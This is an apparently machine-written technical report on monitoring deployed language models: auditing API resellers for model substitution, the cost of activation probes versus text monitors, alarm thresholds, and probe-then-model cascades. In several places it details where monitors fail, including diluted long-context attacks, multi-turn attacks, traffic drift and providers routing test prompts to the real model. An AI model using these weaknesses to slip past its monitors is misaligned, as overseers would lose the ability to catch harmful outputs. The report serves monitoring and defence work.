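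The tests covered 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with each substituted for every other. With 50 responses per prompt, the method detected nearly all of the substitutions, even between models from the same family. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models with calculated costs. If the customer also has stored responses from the likely substitutes, the method can estimate which one the reseller is using and for what share of requests. This worked well in simulations, but the tests did not include a live service that mixes models.

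For GPT-6 Astra, the best option may be KBF, an audit that asks factual questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. A model often repeats the same wrong answer to such a question, and another model is unlikely to share all of its mistakes. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms on 16 unaltered endpoints. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the customer has collected reference answers. In the field, 7 of 28 endpoints gave answers inconsistent with their advertised models.

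A reseller that uses a different model for only some requests is harder to catch. In tests by Cai and colleagues, model equality testing did no better than chance when 20% of the responses came from a quantized version. But in simulations, KBF detected 95% of resellers that answered 15% of requests with another model.

Legitimate differences in settings can cause false alarms. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed the system prompt, the output format or the sampling settings. Even small changes often triggered an alarm, and for GPT-6 Sol every larger change triggered one every time. This sensitivity can help a customer who compares one provider with its own past, since an unannounced change of system prompt is worth knowing about, but it seriously weakens an alarm as evidence of fraud.

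*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish a changed setting from a second model. It runs each response through a local copy of the advertised model and measures how improbable the text is under that model. A different setting tends to make all the responses somewhat more or less probable, while a second model adds a few outliers. The method therefore adjusts for the overall shift and then counts the remaining outliers.

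With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests, and flagged no honest endpoint more than 7% of the time. It completely missed one older Qwen model when the developer's own platform served that model with default settings. After the company widened the thresholds of model equality testing to allow for honest variation, that test detected none of the 10% substitutions. The company was comparing its own method with adapted versions of rival methods, so the results need replication. The method also requires the model's weights, so customers can't use it to check GPT-6 or Claude.

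A dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and send only those to the real model. A test that sends the letter "x" every hour is especially easy to recognise. Varying the prompts makes them harder to spot, but Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test is reliable against a provider that adapts. They suggest secure hardware that can prove which weights a server has loaded. In their trial, it reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load, but a customer can't use it unless the provider installs it.

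### What changed, and did the answers get worse?

Logprob tracking gives the same kind of alarm whether the cause is a new GPU, an edited system prompt or a new model. Audits that compare a reseller's responses with those of known models can suggest a likely substitute, but they can't establish the cause either, because a hidden prompt added by the reseller might make the responses look like another model's.

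The size of the difference is also a weak guide to its effect. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a coding benchmark, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Some pairs were far apart because both endpoints failed in different ways. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that a shift in likelihood predicted fairly well which coding answers would get worse in one Qwen update, but was close to useless in a Llama update.

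Some harmful changes affect only part of the traffic. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the cause. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note that the bugs affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. A check that sends only a few requests could easily miss a fault like this.

A customer has to rerun tasks with known correct results to find out whether a change matters. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small trial of this with Claude models. Moving between versions broke several tasks that required a fixed data format, while database and login functions mostly kept working. Even with the same model, one database function passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause, but it could have been ordinary sampling,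 so a customer should run each task several times before blaming the provider.

*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test requests for which an update changes whether the application answers, refuses or passes the request to a person. If 6 of 200 requests switch from a refusal to an answer, the rate is 3%, and someone can read all six to decide whether the new behaviour is better. The measure misses cases where the application still answers but the answer is now wrong, so the customer also needs to grade the content.

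## What does each signal cost to compute, store and serve?

The model already computes activations and log-probabilities, so using them takes almost no extra arithmetic. An output embedding requires a small extra model, and a text monitor requires a much larger one. But the amount of arithmetic is a poor guide to the total cost. Reflection AI's cyber probe added about 0.0015% to the monitored model's arithmetic, yet it reduced the server's throughput by 4.8% when it shared a GPU with the model. Labelled data, engineering and the review of false alarms can cost more than any of the computing.

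### Arithmetic for one answer

Engineers estimate computation in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Guan and colleagues estimate that monitoring an answer of L tokens takes about 2LH + 2L extra FLOPs with a rolling-window probe, where H is the hidden size of the monitored model, and about 2PL with a text monitor that has P parameters. The factor of 2 is there because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. For a 500-token answer from a 32-billion-parameter model such as Qwen2.5-32B, L is 500 and H is 5,120.

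The table's figures are calculated from these formulas using the example's numbers, not taken from published measurements. The figures for the embedding model and for replay use the text-monitor formula.

| Signal or monitor | Calculation | Extra FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logprob | One addition per token | 500 |
| Last-token probe | 2H | 10,240 |
| Mean probe | LH + 2H | 2.6 million |
| Rolling probe | 2LH + 2L | 5.1 million |
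| Attention probe | 4LH + 5L | 10.2 million |
| Recurrent probe like Reflection AI's | 688,384 per token | 344 million |
| Embedding model, 22 million parameters | 2PL | 22 billion |
| Text monitor, 4 billion parameters | 2PL | 4 trillion |
| Replay through a 32-billion-parameter observer | 2PL | 32 trillion |
| Ten more sampled answers, to measure agreement | 10 × 2PL | 320 trillion |

The first row assumes that the serving software has already computed the probabilities in order to sample. If it samples at a temperature other than 1, it needs a second softmax for the logprobs. That takes about three operations per token for each of the roughly 150,000 vocabulary entries, or about 230 million for the whole answer, which is more than a rolling probe needs. The embedding figure is probably nearly double the true number, because about half the parameters of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a common model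 of this size, are in its token table, and looking up a row takes no multiplication.

By these figures, the 4-billion-parameter text monitor needs about 780,000 times as much arithmetic as the rolling probe. Guan and colleagues published a slightly lower ratio, about 760,000, mainly because their text monitor processed an average of 425 tokens per interaction and the probe 442. When both process the same number of tokens, the ratio is the text monitor's parameter count divided by the monitored model's hidden size. For an 8-billion-parameter monitor and Llama-3.3-70B, which has a hidden size of 8,192, the ratio is about a million, which matches the saving of six orders of magnitude that McKenzie and colleagues report.

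The monitored model needs about 32 trillion FLOPs to write the answer, and the 4-billion-parameter text monitor adds 12.5% to that. Replacing that monitor with a probe therefore saves at most this 12.5%, however large these ratios are. The saving is much bigger if the alternative is a text monitor as capable as the monitored model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues, warns that checking every interaction with such a monitor could double the cost.

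A fair comparison also needs monitors of similar accuracy. Anthropic's linear probes were only as accurate as a classifier 2% of the monitored model's size, so using them instead of that classifier saved about 2% of the monitored model's arithmetic. The retrained final layer was more accurate and would add a little over 1% to the arithmetic of a model with 80 layers.

Replay removes the probe's computational advantage. In the example, replay takes eight times as much arithmetic as the text monitor, so a customer should use a small observer or share a large one among many probes. Goodfire found its probes for Rakuten far cheaper than language-model judges, even though each message still has to pass through Llama 3.1 8B, which takes about 8 trillion FLOPs for 500 tokens. The saving presumably came from avoiding a judge that is larger or writes out its verdict.

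### Long sessions

Text monitors need more compute when they check an agent repeatedly, because they reread the earlier part of the session each time. If a monitor checks a 20,000-token session after every 1,000 tokens, it reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 20,000, for a total of 210,000. A server can cache most of its work on the earlier text. Alfano and colleagues assume that it reuses its work on 85% of the input, close to the rates they recorded for Kimi K3 (86.4%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (82.8%). At that rate, the server has to process only 31,500 of the 210,000 tokens.

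Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so those 31,500 tokens take about 6,600 trillion FLOPs. The Iris Cyber Probe processes each token once and needs about 14 billion FLOPs for the whole session. The true gap is wider, because the estimate for Kimi K3 leaves out the FLOPs for computing attention over the cached text.

Some probes need far more computation than others in long sessions. Alfano and colleagues also tested a probe with full attention, which compares each token with every earlier one. By their formula, it needs about 16 times as much arithmetic as the Iris probe at 20,000 tokens and about 150 times as much at 200,000. In their tests, it was slightly worse than the Iris probe at finding harmful steps.

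### Storage

An operator running a live probe can discard each activation after scoring it, but might keep activations to train a new probe or investigate an incident. Storing them gets expensive quickly. The next table gives the calculated size of each signal for the same 500-token answer and for a month with one million such answers a day.

| Stored data | Calculation | One answer | One month |
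|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from one layer, 16 bits | 500 × 5,120 × 2 bytes | 5.1 MB | 154 TB |
| Activations from all 64 layers | 64 times as much | 328 MB | 9,800 TB |
| One averaged activation | 5,120 × 2 bytes | 10 kB | 307 GB |
| 20 logprobs per token | 500 × 20 × 8 bytes | 80 kB | 2.4 TB |
| Output embedding, 384 dimensions | 384 × 4 bytes | 1.5 kB | 46 GB |
| The text itself | About 4 bytes per token | 2 kB | 60 GB |

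Each logprob takes eight bytes, four for the token's number in the vocabulary and four for the value. API responses are much larger because they use JSON, a text format that repeats the field names for every entry. A response with 10,000 alternative tokens can take several hundred kilobytes, while the text of the answer takes about two kilobytes.

Compression reduces the storage needed for activations only modestly. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports that one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11 kB per token. The model's hidden size is 7,168, so each uncompressed vector would take up about 14 kB at 16 bits.

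If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, storing one month's activations from one layer would cost about $3,100 a month, and storing the logprobs about $50. An operator can avoid most of this cost by storing only the text and rerunning the model on a sample of it when a new probe needs training. Storing one averaged vector per answer is also cheap, but only a mean probe can use it.

### Why a tiny calculation can slow a server

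The best evidence on how a probe affects serving speed comes from Alfano and colleagues, who ran Beam on four Nvidia B300 GPUs with between 1 and 64 users at once. They released each token only after its probe score arrived. With 64 users, running the probe on one of the model's own GPUs reduced throughput (tokens produced per second) by 4.8%. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the median time for a full response rose from 3.16 to 3.72 seconds.

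The probe slowed Beam far more than its FLOP count would predict. Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 46 billion FLOPs. The probe adds about 690,000, or 0.0015%, which is too little to cause a measurable slowdown by itself. The throughput loss was roughly 3,000 times larger than that share. FLOP counts leave out the time spent moving data through memory, communicating between GPUs and scheduling work, and in this test every token also had to wait for its score.

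Moving the probe to a fifth GPU cut the throughput loss to 0.6%, and the median response took 3.50 seconds. But the operator then pays for five GPUs, and throughput per GPU is about 20% lower than without a probe, so having the probe share the model's four GPUs is much cheaper. One scoring GPU might serve several copies of the model and spread this cost, but the team tested it with only one copy.

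The 0.6% loss is too small to measure reliably because throughput without a probe drifted by up to 1.4% between control runs. About 0.8 points of the 4.8% loss came from a slightly longer measurement period.

An extra half-second per call is a minor nuisance in a chat, but an agent that calls the model 50 times in a row would finish about 28 seconds later. An operator could avoid most of the wait by releasing tokens immediately and stopping the answer if a score that arrives later crosses the threshold, but a few harmful tokens might be released before the answer stops.

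### Getting activations out of a serving engine

Researchers usually run probes on one conversation at a time, but commercial servers use engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which process many at once. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library of the same name that runs probes inside vLLM. The library shows how much work it takes to turn a trained probe into a live monitor.

The engine mixes tokens from different requests in each pass. Suppose one pass has processed the first 512 tokens of request B's prompt, and a later pass covers token 501 of request A and the next 300 tokens of B's prompt. The engine puts the later pass's vectors in one array with 301 rows. Row 1 belongs to A, and rows 2 to 301 are tokens 513 to 812 of B. The following pass may contain different requests in a different order. Undercurrent therefore reads the engine's schedule at every pass to match each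 row to its request and position, because a mistake could stop the wrong user's conversation.

The probe also needs the same kind of vectors it was trained on. Some vLLM layers return the residual stream in two parts, which the next layer adds. Code that copies only the first part gets the output of the feed-forward step, and the probe then produces useless scores without any error message. Undercurrent adds the parts itself. Khatri tested this by running two tiny models in both vLLM and a simpler engine, and requiring each model's activations to agree within 0.1% across the two engines.

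Undercurrent then copies the selected vectors from the GPU to the computer's main memory, where the probe runs either inline or asynchronously. An inline probe runs before generation continues and can stop the request, although vLLM usually generates at least one more token first. A slow inline probe also delays every other request in the same pass, because the engine processes them together. An asynchronous probe reads activations from a queue while generation continues, so it normally adds no delay but may flag a problem late.

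If an asynchronous probe falls behind, the operator has to choose between losing data and slowing the model. Khatri tested this with a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation. The probe missed about half of the activations when the queue discarded the excess, and throughput fell by 53% when the model had to wait instead. Discarding is a bad choice for a probe that looks for short harmful passages, because the discarded activations may include those from the passage.

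The library's other timings come from a laptop CPU running GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. With ordinary probes, throughput stayed within 7% of the model's throughput without probes, which itself varied by about 5% between runs. Eight small neural-network probes took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of a 47-millisecond step. If a GPU needed 10 milliseconds per step, the same probe time would be 13% of it. Khatri has not measured the overhead on a GPU, so these results are weak evidence about the overhead on a commercial server.

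Undercurrent also requires the engine to switch off CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of operations that a GPU can repeat without new instructions from the CPU. The library uses hooks, pieces of Python code that run when a layer finishes, and CUDA graphs skip them. Goodfire also did without CUDA graphs when it collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, but it needed only prefill, where they matter less. Switching them off during decoding can slow the model even before the probe runs. Alfano and colleagues avoided this by keeping them on for decoding in their SGLang tests.

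Capturing a layer's activations adds little delay by itself. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* measured this in October 2026 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Capture added no measurable delay to a single request, which took about 26 milliseconds per pass, and 0.067% to a batch of eight. The captured data took up 4 to 41 MiB of memory, depending on text length. The test did not include a probe, and it used a much smaller model than Beam. Still, it suggests that scoring and coordination caused most of the 4.8% loss, and that reading the activations caused very little.

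### A monthly bill for one million answers a day

A company whose assistant writes one million 500-token answers a day produces 15 billion tokens in a 30-day month. The table gives the estimated cost of checking them all, based on assumed GPU rental prices and excluding prompt tokens.

| Monitor | Price used | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | $0.02 per million tokens | $300 |
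| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | $0.13 per million tokens | $1,950 |
| Small embedding model on a rented T4 GPU | $0.50 per hour | $360 |
| 4-billion-parameter text monitor on a rented data-centre GPU | $3 per hour | $2,160 |
| Kimi K3 through an API | $3.00 per million tokens | $45,000 |

The two OpenAI prices date from the models' launch in January 2024 and may have changed since. The Kimi K3 price comes from SemiAnalysis and is probably for uncached input. Using Kimi K3 would cost more than that price suggests, because each call also needs a policy prompt and the model always reasons before giving a verdict.

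Zanbaghi and colleagues measured 8 milliseconds per text for the small embedding model on a T4, an older and inexpensive GPU. The model has a 256-token limit, so a 500-token answer needs two passes, or 16 milliseconds. One million answers a day would keep the GPU busy for 4.4 hours, so it could handle traffic at five times the average rate. Processing several answers at once would be faster.

A CPU may also be enough. A server CPU that sustained 300 billion operations per second would take about 70 milliseconds per answer by the FLOP estimate above, or about 20 hours for the million answers. That leaves little room for busy periods, so the company would probably want two such servers. Speed depends heavily on the processor and the software, but the company could measure it with a short test on its own answers.

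Zanbaghi and colleagues estimate that their monitoring adds less than 0.5% to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter model. This is reasonable for the arithmetic, but the monitoring takes 8 milliseconds, which is 1.8% of the 450 milliseconds they report for the model's own answer. Even 450 milliseconds looks too short for ordinary answers. A T4 GPU needs about 50 milliseconds per token just to read 16 GB of weights from memory, so it could write only about nine tokens in that time. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to process and answer the two test questions that the method adds to each prompt.

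With a hosted embedding service, the company doesn't have to run a server, but the network trip can easily take longer than the 8 milliseconds of computing. The delay matters only if the application holds back the answer until the check finishes. The service also receives the full text of every answer, including any personal data, so the company has to accept the service's rules on storage and use. This adds little exposure if the same provider already runs the chat model. If not, running a local embedding model is worth the modest effort.

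The 760,000-fold ratio makes the small text monitor look more expensive than it is. If its GPU sustained 300 trillion operations per second, it would be busy for less than four hours a day, and the monitor's cost would fall to about $330 a month if other work filled the remaining time. A probe might cost about the same. If the main model ran on four GPUs at $3 an hour each, a 4.8% loss of throughput would cost about $415 a month. The 4.8% comes from much longer agent sessions on a larger model, so a probe on short answers could well cost less. Still, the two costs are close enough for short answers that the choice should probably depend on accuracy.

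A company can also run the more compute-intensive monitor only on suspicious cases, which helped *Constitutional Classifiers++* reduce computing overhead by a factor of 5.4. Tests for whether a model has changed add little to the bill because their cost, a dollar or two per endpoint per year, doesn't grow with traffic.

### Labels, engineers and false alarms

Probes have high fixed costs. Guan and colleagues used 20,000 labelled answers. Labelling that many would cost a company about $10,000 if it paid people $30 an hour and they labelled one answer a minute.

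Alfano and colleagues don't report the cost of labelling their million chunks with a language model. Their training conversations averaged about 40,000 tokens, so a labelling model that read everything up to each chunk would process about 20,000 tokens per chunk, or 21 billion in total. At Kimi K3's price, that would cost about $63,000 for one question per chunk. Caching would reduce this a lot, but they asked several questions about each chunk, which would increase it. Labelling is a one-off expense, unlike a text monitor, which costs money every month.

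The engineering work is harder to estimate. Undercurrent has about 10,800 lines of code and 13,600 lines of tests. Its vLLM version depends on undocumented vLLM internals, so it supports only one minor release, and upgrading vLLM may mean repairing the monitor. Alfano and colleagues have published instructions for adding their probe to SGLang and vLLM, which should save others some of this work.

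If integrating a probe cost $40,000 in engineers' time and running it were free, it would pay for itself in about a year and a half compared with a $2,160-a-month text monitor, or in less than a month compared with Kimi K3 at $45,000 a month. Probes therefore make most sense for large providers and for long sessions that need constant checks.

Computing time is a small part of refitting a probe after a model update. At 300 trillion operations per second, one GPU could run the 20,000 training answers through a new 32-billion-parameter model in about half an hour. Reflection AI's training set of 2.1 billion tokens would take about 90 GPU-hours on Beam, or roughly $270 at the assumed rent. Searching for a good design adds to this. Alfano and colleagues compared 648 configurations over three layers, and storing the activations from all three at 16 bits would take about 65 TB. An embedding monitor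 needs no new activations after an update, but its reference answers may be out of date if the new model writes differently.

False alarms could easily become the largest expense. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* lists human review among the costs it did not measure. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of the million daily answers, reviewers would have 1,000 false alarms to read each day. At two minutes each and $30 an hour, that would cost $30,000 a month. A more accurate monitor that halved the false alarms would save $15,000 a month, nearly seven times the cost of the small text monitor.

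## How are alarm thresholds set, kept valid and combined across signals?

To set an alarm threshold, an operator scores a set of safe cases and picks a level that only a small share of them exceed. Harmful use is so rare that this share often has to be far below 1%, and the threshold can stop working when the users, the tasks or the model change. Google DeepMind and Anthropic therefore combine monitors, using a probe that needs little compute to score every case and a language model to check only the cases the probe flags.

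### Why a 1% false-positive rate is too high

Suppose a model writes a million answers a day, 100 of them harmful. A monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. If π is the share of answers that are harmful, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

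When π is this small, the false-positive rate F matters far more than the recall R. Perfect recall would add only five correct alarms a day. Lowering F to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false alarms a day, and roughly half of the remaining alarms would be correct.

How low F has to be depends on what an alarm does. A rate of 1% is fine if an alarm only sends the answer to a second monitor, but it is too high if an alarm blocks the answer, because almost 10,000 harmless requests would fail every day.

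### Choosing a threshold on safe cases

For a 1% false-alarm target, the operator can score 10,000 safe answers not used in training and put the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. A random sample of real traffic usually works, since only about one answer in the 10,000 would be harmful. Someone should still read the highest-scoring answers, because at a 0.01% target that one harmful answer could set the threshold by itself.

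The false-positive rate in use can be far from the target. One cause is a small calibration set. Guan and colleagues used 51 safe responses to set their mean probe's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, but the actual rate was 19%. Another cause is a difference in traffic. At the same thresholds, Reflection AI's probe flagged harmless sessions about ten times as often in its main test as in a set of coding sessions. An operator can spot this drift by plotting the share of traffic that raises an alarm each day. A jump could come from users asking for different things or attacking more often, so someone has to read a sample of the new alarms to find out which.

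Repeated checks also raise the false-positive rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that a 5% false-positive rate per check becomes 40% per task with 10 independent checks and 64% with 20. Running several monitors side by side has a similar effect. If a company runs 10 monitors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, up to 10% of harmless answers will trigger at least one of them. The company should therefore set one overall limit on the false-positive rate and divide it among the monitors.

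Adaptive attackers reduce the accuracy of every kind of monitor, so recall measured on old attacks is usually too optimistic.

### How many safe cases are enough?

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, published in October 2026, uses a standard statistical bound to choose thresholds from a limited number of safe cases. Suppose the operator will accept false alarms on at most 5% of safe cases and puts the threshold at the highest score among m of them. The threshold is too low only if all m cases happened to score below the level that 5% of safe traffic exceeds. If the cases are independent, the probability of this is 0.95ᵐ, which first falls below 5% at m = 59. For a false-alarm budget α and an accepted risk δ that the bound fails,

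m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

The table applies this formula with δ = 5%. The study gives the first two figures, and the others follow from the same calculation.

| False-alarm budget | Safe cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These are minimums, and a threshold at the highest safe score may miss many harmful cases. With more safe cases, the operator can lower the threshold to the r-th highest safe score, using the largest r for which the 95th percentile of a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution is within the budget, where m is the number of safe cases. With 100 safe cases and a 5% budget, r is 2, so one of the 100 may exceed the threshold. If five were allowed to exceed it, the rate in the sample would be 5%, but the true rate could easily be higher.

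With too few safe cases, no threshold meets the false-positive budget and the monitor abstains, meaning it never raises an alarm. Its false-positive rate is then zero, but it also misses every unsafe case.

The study tried this on four tasks. In the first, the monitor had to recognise high-stakes requests. In the second, it predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. In the third, it predicted whether an agent in AgentDojo, the test suite with planted instructions, would carry out a planted instruction it had just read. In the fourth, it predicted whether a browser agent would fail at its task. The table shows the results for probes on activations.

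| Task | Safe cases for calibration | FPR at 5% budget | FPR at 10% budget | Recall at 5% budget | Recall at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 1.8% | 8.7% | 71.9% | 77.8% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 0% | 18.7% | 5.3% | 52.6% |
| Browser-agent failures | 23 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

The bound failed on the planted instructions, where the probe flagged 14 of the 75 safe test cases at the 10% budget. If those cases had come from the same population as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the two sets almost certainly differed. They covered different user tasks, and the bound holds only when future cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

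One group of users can also get most of the false alarms even when the average rate is low. A text-based monitor in the same test flagged 2.7% of safe cases overall at the 5% budget, but 14.3% of those that involved the messaging app Slack.

The planted-instruction test also shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can still be of little use at a particular threshold. A second probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. With false alarms limited to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. Each case contained ten attempts, and a single high-scoring safe attempt counted as a false alarm, so this test was harder than monitoring an agent that tries once. The study also had fewer of these cases than the minimum of 40 it had set in advance.

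### Do activations add anything to a good text-based monitor?

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* compared its probes with text-based monitors and then combined the two. For planted instructions, it used a strong text-based monitor that drew on word patterns, information about the tools, and forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had read the same history. Adding activations to this monitor did not help. At the 10% budget, the combined monitor caught the same cases as the text-based one, and at the 5% budget it caught one case while the text-based one caught two.

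Activations helped predict refusals, raising recall from 61% to 72% at the 5% budget and from 74% to 78% at the 10% budget. The text-based monitor in this comparison also used forecasts from the Qwen model. About a fifth of the test requests had also appeared in the training data, but the improvement remained when these were excluded. For high-stakes requests, activations raised recall at the 5% budget from 38% to 64%, but this gain is less impressive because the text-based monitor used only words.

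The model computes its activations from the input, so in principle a perfect reader of the full input would gain nothing from them. If adding activations improves a text-based monitor, that monitor had missed something it could have inferred from the text. The benefit of adding them therefore likely depends on how strong the text monitor is, and an operator has to test the combination on their own task.

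### What went wrong with long prompts to Gemini

Google DeepMind found a similar problem with changing traffic when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt. The team trained most of them only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which it made by surrounding a request with software code.

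| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

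Mean pooling and attention missed most long attacks because the surrounding code diluted the harmful request. MultiMax avoids this by replacing each attention head's weighted average with its single highest token score, but it raises more false alarms. The rolling attention probe is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens,

S = maxₜ (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ)

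where j runs over the ten tokens ending at t, vⱼ is how harmful token j looks and aⱼ is its attention weight. The highest window becomes the score of the whole prompt.

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory. Changing the pooling is a much better fix for a team that retrains often.

Even with the new pooling, the rolling attention probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation and flagged 11% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The training data already included both kinds of conversation, along with short harmless questions that looked like attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* concludes that a probe needs both varied training data and suitable pooling to work across different kinds of traffic.

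The team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, rather than using a fixed budget like those above. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Suppose a higher threshold lowers false alarms on ordinary traffic from 1.0% to 0.5% but raises missed attacks from 10% to 14%. The weighted reduction in false alarms (50 × 0.5 = 25) is larger than the weighted increase in missed attacks (5 × 4 = 20), so the team would choose the higher threshold. This method makes the trade-off explicit but doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate. The rolling attention probe flagged 0.7% of short coding prompts, which would be about 7,000 false alarms per million.

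### Two thresholds and a second monitor

A probe's mistakes tend to be cases it was unsure about. Google DeepMind's cascade therefore uses two thresholds, t₀ and t₁, on the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ t₀, treat the prompt as harmless
- if t₀ < s < t₁, ask a language model
- if s ≥ t₁, treat the prompt as harmful

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly 1/50 of Flash's cost. Sending 8% of prompts would cost about 1/12 as much as checking them all if the prompts were equally long, so the prompts sent to Flash may have been shorter than average, or the two figures may come from different thresholds.

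The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the team drew the cost curve by trying many thresholds on the test data. Gemini 2.5 Pro is more expensive than Flash but had a higher weighted error when each was used alone, and cascades with Flash as the second stage were better at every cost.

A second stage greatly reduces the base-rate problem. In the earlier example, suppose the first stage passes on 98% of the harmful answers and 5% of the harmless ones. The second monitor then checks 98 harmful answers and 49,995 harmless ones. If it flags 97% of those harmful answers and 0.1% of the harmless ones, the cascade raises 95 correct alarms and 50 false ones, compared with 9,999 false alarms for the single monitor.

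That calculation assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent, but a harmless question about malware is likely to trigger both. If the second monitor would flag 0.1% of all harmless traffic and the first monitor sent it every one of those answers, there would be 1,000 false alarms instead of 50. The operator should therefore measure the second monitor's false-positive rate on the cases the first one sends it.

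### Production cascades at Anthropic and OpenAI

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's first stage either clears an exchange or passes it to the second stage, so its false alarms use computing time but don't cause refusals. This design is the same as removing t₁ from Google DeepMind's rule, and it gives each threshold a separate purpose. In an early version, the team set the first threshold so that almost all of its known attacks went on to the second stage. It set the second to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

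Both stages of the earlier cascade were language models. The first was about a third the size of the second, but it accounted for 77% of the compute because it processed all traffic, while only about 10% reached the second stage. The final system replaces the first stage with a linear probe, and its second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate text classifier. It uses one-eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade and less than 1/40 as much as a single large classifier that reads every exchange.

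When Anthropic ran the final system silently on production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, down from 0.38% for the company's first published system. At 0.05%, a million exchanges would produce 500 flags, some of them correct. Few ordinary conversations resemble the help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the classifiers are meant to detect. Misuse is harder to detect in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions, so 0.05% isn't a fair target for Google DeepMind's cybersecurity probes.

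*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, reports that both companies have deployed cascades that begin with a probe.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring the company's own agents with activation probes as layer 0, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a response by people. For customers, OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra with activation classifiers that can intervene in sensitive areas. It says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Because some of the users affected are harmless, ChatGPT and Codex let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This is a sensible alternative to raising the threshold because it makes false alarms less disruptive.

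Monitoring everything takes a lot of computing, even for large developers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, notes that OpenAI's misalignment checks on GPT-6 Astra's tool use take a significant amount.

### A cascade for an API customer

A customer without activations can build the same structure from other signals. For misuse, the first stage could be a classifier on embeddings of each prompt and answer, trained on labelled examples. For factual errors, it could be an entropy score computed from the logprobs, if the API returns them. The customer clears the low-scoring answers and sends the rest to a text monitor. Leaving out the upper threshold, as Anthropic does, is safer because neither signal is accurate enough to flag an answer without the text monitor's check. An answer without logprobs should go straight to the text monitor.

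There seems to be no published test of a live cascade of this kind. The closest example is OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which combines simple classifiers on embeddings with reasoning models to find conversations worth using in safety evaluations. This supports the idea that embeddings can narrow down a large body of text. But missing some harmful conversations matters less when collecting examples than in a live monitor, where later stages never check the conversations that the first stage misses.

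A cascade saves little unless its first stage is quite accurate. Suppose the scores of good and bad answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the customer wants 95% of the bad answers to reach the text monitor. The table shows how many good answers would also reach it.

| AUROC of the first stage | Good answers sent to the text monitor |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
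| 0.99 | 5% |

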